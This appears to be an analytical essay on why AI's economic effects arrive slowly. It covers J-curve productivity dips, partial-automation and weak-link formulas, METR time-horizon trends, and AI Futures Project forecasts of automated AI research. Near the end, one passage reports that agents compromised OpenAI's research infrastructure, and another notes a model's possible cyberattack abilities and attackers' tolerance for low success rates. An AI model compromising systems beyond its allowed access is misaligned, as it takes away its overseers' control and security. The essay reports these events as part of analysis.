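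In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required rebuilding the factory, so an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait.

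Adding a chatbot to an otherwise unchanged office is like using the large motor to drive the old shafts. Slow organisations only partly explain the delay in either case, though. Motors improved and electricity became cheaper over those forty years, and AI models are improving much faster than motors did.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why measured productivity can fall before it rises, tracing the shape of a J. When employees redesign procedures or clean up data, they create something of lasting value, but national statistics mostly do not count it as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are making this investment. Later it is too high, because the statistics count the extra output but not the earlier investment that helps to produce it. By the paper's estimate, correcting for such investment related to computer hardware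 and software would make US productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% higher than the official figure.

Suppose the wholesaler has ten office workers, each producing 100 units of output a year. Two of them spend the first year reorganising customer records and procedures so that agents can use them, and one continues for a second year. After that, all ten do their normal work and produce 15% more.

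| Year | Workers on normal work | Output of each | Total output | Cumulative gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 800 | −200 |
| 2 | 9 | 100 | 900 | −300 |
| 3 | 10 | 115 | 1,150 | −150 |
| 4 | 10 | 115 | 1,150 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 115 | 1,150 | +150 |

A survey at the end of the second year would count this project as a failure, although it breaks even two years later and then makes a profit.

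But a failing project looks the same at that stage. If the agents' judgement is so poor that output rises by only 3%, the wholesaler gains 30 units a year and needs ten years to recover the 300. Nobody could tell from the first two years' results which of the two projects was failing. People can therefore use the J-curve to excuse almost any early disappointment, and it supports the claim about organisation only where companies have made the investment.

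Most companies seem to have hardly begun to reorganise, since they use AI only experimentally and in a few functions. If many were in the dip of the J-curve, more executives should report a fall in productivity, but nearly nine in ten report no effect. For most companies, the low returns of 2026 probably reflect light use and little change in how they work, rather than a large investment that has yet to pay off. The surveys do not show whether these companies hold back because reorganising is hard or because the models are not yet good enough to make it worthwhile.

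### Can AI do part of its own integration?

An AI agent can do some of the work of reorganising an office, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. It can write the software that connects two systems, find duplicate customer records, or draft a description of how staff handle complaints. Agents have rewritten very large programs in weeks, and they can operate some old systems through their on-screen interfaces. If agents did half of the wholesaler's reorganisation, the loss would be 150 units instead of 300, and the project would break even a year earlier.

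MIT NANDA's interviews fit this argument. The specialised tools that succeeded needed little setup, while those that needed extensive customisation often stalled at the pilot stage. If agents make customisation cheap, some of the stalled projects could become worthwhile.

The saving depends on how much of the work agents can do and how well they do it. If half the cost of a reorganisation is retraining staff, negotiating with suppliers and agreeing who may approve what, even an agent that does the rest perfectly cannot cut the cost by more than half. Mistakes in the agent's half can also be expensive. An agent that wrongly merges two hotels' records will cause errors in every later quote and invoice for both, and staff may not notice for months.

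Cleaning up records therefore takes the kind of judgement that models still partly lack. As models improve, reorganising should become cheaper, and some limits that now look organisational will turn out to have depended on the model. Better models won't remove the other limits. For example, an agent can show that the wholesaler's regional managers all calculate discounts differently, but somebody with authority over them has to make them use the same method.

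## What does this imply for forecasts of AI's effects?

Two forecasters can agree on what today's models can do and still disagree by decades about when the effects will arrive, largely because one attributes the small effects so far to slow organisations and the other to the models.

### How the assumed bottleneck changes a forecast

Suppose AI does 5% of office work today. These numbers and those that follow are invented.

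- One forecaster thinks current models could already do 40% of the work, but that companies close only a tenth of the gap between possible and actual use each year.
- Another thinks that models with today's judgement could do only 10%, but that companies quickly adopt whatever works and close half the gap each year.
- A third thinks that models could do 40%, and that agents will soon need so little integration that companies can close half of that larger gap each year.

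If U is the share of work that AI does, C the share it could do, and a the fraction of the gap that companies close in a year, then next year's share is

U + a(C − U).

The last column of the table assumes that better models add 10 percentage points to C every year.

| What limits use | Share after five years if models stop improving | Share if models keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| Slow organisations | 19% | 32% |
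| The models | 10% | 50% |
| Neither, because agents need little integration | 39% | 79% |

If organisations are the limit, about half of the five-year growth happens even if models never improve, because companies are still adopting the abilities that models already have. If the models are the limit, almost all of the growth depends on better ones. The third forecaster expects offices to start using the existing but unused abilities within a few years, whether or not models improve.

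The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to be large but to unfold over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption, and argue that the last two move only as fast as people and institutions change. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences, because people have to find out how a system fails before they rely on it.

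OpenAI's answer is in effect the third forecast, since it argues that an agent able to use a company's existing applications can start on the first day. This could remove much of the delay from building connections, but less of the delay from establishing trust. A company needs about 3,000 invoices in a row without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that an agent makes such mistakes in fewer than one invoice in 1,000. A wholesaler that sends 50 invoices a month would wait five years for that evidence, while a large bank might have it within days. A vendor could pool results from many customers, but only to the extent that their invoices are alike.

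### How much partial automation can deliver

Most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot. Let a job take one unit of time, and let AI speed up a share s of it by a factor of k. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the faster part now takes s/k, so the whole job gets done

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as fast.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
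|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI does 80% of a job ten times faster, a further tenfold gain in speed raises the overall speedup from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Extending AI to 95% of the job at the old speed raises it to 6.9 times. A task can stay outside AI's share because nobody gave the agent access, because the model lacks the judgement, or because the law requires a person. The formula gives the same result in each case, so it does not support either side of the dispute. It implies that gains can stay modest for a long time and then grow quickly as AI takes on the last tasks.

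Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies in weak-link models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that if different kinds of work are hard to substitute for one another, growth depends on the tasks that are essential and hard to improve, however good the economy becomes at everything else.

How tightly the weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. Suppose AI multiplies the output of some tasks by k, and that those tasks account for a share s of spending at the start. If nothing else changes, total output rises by a factor of

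[(1 − s) + s·k^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

When σ is 0.5, this becomes the earlier partial-automation formula. When σ is 1, the formula is undefined, so we use its limit, k^s. The table gives the results for s = 80%.

| Elasticity σ | Output with k = 10 | Output with unlimited k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 6.3 times | no limit |
| 2 | 7.5 times | no limit |

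The same improvement in AI could therefore less than double output or raise it without limit, depending on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI. If σ is 0.5, eliminating the cost of tasks that account for 2% of spending raises output by only 2%. Such a model fits the history of computing, which became enormously cheaper without a matching jump in economic growth. The limit disappears if AI can do every essential task, so a forecaster who accepts that weak links constrain output can still expect explosive growth eventually.

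Evidence from AI laboratories has already weakened the most pessimistic forecasts. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's finding of a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold. By the partial-automation formula, if AI makes a laboratory's progress 1.7 times as fast, the work it cannot speed up took at most 59% of the original time. The maximum overall speedup could still be 2 or 20. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress later, and thinks this was always the more plausible bottleneck.

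OpenAI expects something similar in its own work. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

The formula holds only if the job stays the same, so it fails when people reorganise the work. Suppose a quote takes the linen wholesaler 100 minutes, of which 80 are drafting and 20 are a manager's approval. If AI drafts ten times faster, the quote takes 28 minutes, and even instant drafting would leave the 20 minutes of approval. But if the wholesaler also decides that only one quote in five needs approval, the average falls to 12 minutes. That is more than eight times as fast as before, while the formula's limit was five times.

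It can also predict too large a gain. AI may add work, such as checking and repairing an agent's output, and if that takes longer than the time saved, the job slows down, as it did for the programmers in METR's first trial. Parts of a job may also run at the same time, and speeding up one of them doesn't finish the job sooner if another takes longer. And people do more of a task when it becomes quicker, as Anthropic's researchers did with experiments, so measuring the gain by how long today's output would have taken without AI overstates it.

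### METR's trend, and the horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Forecasters who expect fast change usually start from METR's time horizons. Kinniment and colleagues report that these double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in the autumn of 2028 (calculated here).

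The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even if the horizons were off by a factor of 2.3, a date forecast from the trend would shift by only about four months.

However, equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the early growth in horizons was easier to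 achieve than it looked.

A larger worry is which tasks the time horizon measures. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers, although the graph is based on software tasks. Data from inside AI companies offer a check against real work.

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the requests by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to intervene at least once. OpenAI still concluded that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that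 would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the models.

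Naam converted models' scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons and divided these by the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the ratios were 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Using the most advanced model as of 1 September instead of a matched one raised the ratios to 133 and 177. That model's converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own work and 9 minutes for Google's.

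The gap is probably real but smaller than these ratios. METR's estimate of 27 hours for public models is the horizon at 50% success. In METR's data, the 80% horizon has been between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon, so for these models it should be roughly 4 to 7 hours. Naam's derived figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is about four to six times as long, and unreleased models can explain only part of that difference if the conversion uses public scores. If the conversion overshoots by the same factor for the matched models, the ratio of 33 falls to roughly 6 to 8 (calculated here).

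The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's figure.

Critics have objected to Naam that some real tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of researchers' requests to an agent cannot succeed, because the idea is wrong or the data do not exist. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed at 94% of the others. On the curve with a falling failure rate that Ord discussed, and with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the impossible requests would cut the 80% horizon from about 4 hours to 28 minutes, but the 50% horizon only to about 17 hours. METR's tasks have known solutions, so a modest number of impossible requests could account for much of the difference between the two sets of data.

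Critics also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead. Such a lead would matter for forecasts about Anthropic, but it cannot explain why OpenAI's models do worse on OpenAI's work than their benchmark scores suggest.

A constant gap would affect a forecast far less than a difference in growth rate. At METR's pace, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months, and a gap of six- to eightfold is a delay of nine to eleven months. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. A 12-minute horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would reach an 8-hour working day in about 19 months. If it doubled half as fast, that would take more than three years. But June to October is only about one doubling at METR's pace, too short a period to establish a different trend, and Fithian's result suggests that horizons between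 2 and 30 minutes are a poor measure of progress.

The internal data also give forecasters a reason to doubt that poor integration is the bottleneck. OpenAI's agents have excellent tools and wide access to the company's systems, yet they still fall short on real work. More likely, either the models lack some ability that the work needs, or the agents lack knowledge that exists only in researchers' heads.

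### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Its forecasts mostly concern milestones inside the leading AI lab. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, is reached when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

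In the first three months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's founders, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August his median was November 2027, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much AI helps programmers now. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple method. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at a leading laboratory. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that u − 1 doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder arrives when u reaches 20. The wait in months is then

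5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

The table keeps these guesses and changes only the starting value in August 2026. Apart from Kokotajlo's own date, the results are calculated here.

| Current speedup u | Where the number comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's follow-up trial, low end | May 2030 |
| 1.2 | METR's follow-up trial, high end | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
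| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Using METR's measured time savings instead of the staff survey makes the forecast dates 20 to 32 months later, with the rest of the calculation unchanged. METR believes its trial understated the speedup, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

In November the group moved its dates forward again, and the biggest reason was METR's twofold estimate. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They used several methods to reach their dates.

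| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speedup per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI leads | Late 2027 |
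| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them rely on data about Anthropic. If Anthropic's figures overstate the effect of AI, most of the dates are too early for the same reason. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November. A surprise of that size is a reason to revise the model, as Lifland and colleagues did, but also to doubt the measurement, particularly as METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3.

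By contrast, Google's safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some components. Google may be behind Anthropic in using AI for research, or it may have set a higher bar for "significant". Either way, a forecast based on one company does not automatically apply to the whole industry.

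The dates also assume that companies go as fast as they can, which already looks doubtful. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model in late November over concerns about safety and self-improvement, and OpenAI joined its call for a slower pace without committing to specific steps. A partial slowdown may have less effect than it appears to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

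### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

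With less than a month to go, the January forecast of 24 hours looks better than the corrected forecast of 100, since METR's figure is up to 27 hours. The comparison is imperfect because METR now uses harder tasks, and in March Cotra had expected METR to struggle to build tasks long enough to measure the real figure. A single noisy estimate of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, prompted the correction, which raised the forecast by a factor of four.

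Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without any sudden jump. Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by at most 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

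*AI 2027* has held up better than many readers expected. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, they calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures use different measures, and the second relies on METR's estimate, so they do not show that the world overtook the scenario within three months.

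In METR's first trial, economists and machine learning specialists expected AI to cut the time programmers took by almost 40%, but it increased that time by 19%. Forecasters who assumed that progress in models would translate directly into progress at work have tended to expect too much too soon, while several who forecast the models themselves expected too little. These cases are few and selective, since people are more likely to write about forecasts that went wrong. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if something other than benchmark ability limits most uses of AI.

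Kapoor finds the weak results on open-ended work unsurprising. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests and that much more work was needed to understand what models can do. His and Narayanan's forecast is harder to score than the others, because after a year and a half there is little to distinguish effects that will take decades from effects that will never come.

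### Effects that do not need wide adoption

Slow adoption delays an effect only if the effect depends on many organisations changing how they work. AI research depends on a handful of companies, so their use of agents can affect how soon the next model arrives before banks, for example, redesign their procedures. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. By November, the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

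Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies apply roughly 10,000 times as much computing to their own use of AI as ordinary users do. The number is imprecise, but it suggests that the share of firms using AI, as measured in company surveys, is a poor guide to what a few laboratories can do with the same models and far more computing, or with models that nobody else has.

Cotra takes the argument furthest. If AI that speeds up research leads to better AI, which speeds up research again, a naive extrapolation of METR's estimate reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed amount of computing power. AI could take over the research without progress continuing to accelerate if improvements became harder to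 find or had to wait for larger training runs.

A superhuman AI researcher inside a laboratory would not change most offices overnight. The AI Futures Project could therefore be right about 2027 while productivity statistics barely move, which would also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption. The two forecasts conflict over what would happen next. Adoption need not take decades if AI can do the integration work itself and earn people's trust quickly.

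Misuse depends even less on adoption than research does, because a criminal group has no security department to persuade and no staff to retrain. Misuse also requires much less reliability. A company that lets an agent make payments wants it to succeed almost every time, whereas an attacker may be satisfied with one success in ten attempts if failures have few consequences. The table uses the same curve as before, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

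| Success rate the user needs | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 99% | about a minute and a half |
| 80% | about 4 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 10% | about 200 hours |

The ends of the table are extrapolations. With a constant failure rate, the last figure would be about 90 hours. Repeated attempts at one task also tend to succeed or fail together, so retrying helps an attacker less than it would if the attempts were independent. But the differences are so large that the same model can be far too unreliable for a payroll department and good enough for someone who can keep retrying for a week, so no single horizon works for every forecast.

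Accidents inside laboratories also don't depend on customers adopting AI. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. In August, it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, and it moved work on the model into more secure environments. Restrictions like these are the main bottleneck on misuse, because attackers need access to a capable model.

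Slow integration can increase the harm from misuse. An attacker needs only one agent that works once, but a hospital defending itself has to find its old systems, test the repairs and get permission to install them. If organisations are the bottleneck, they will delay the benefits of AI without delaying some of its dangers.
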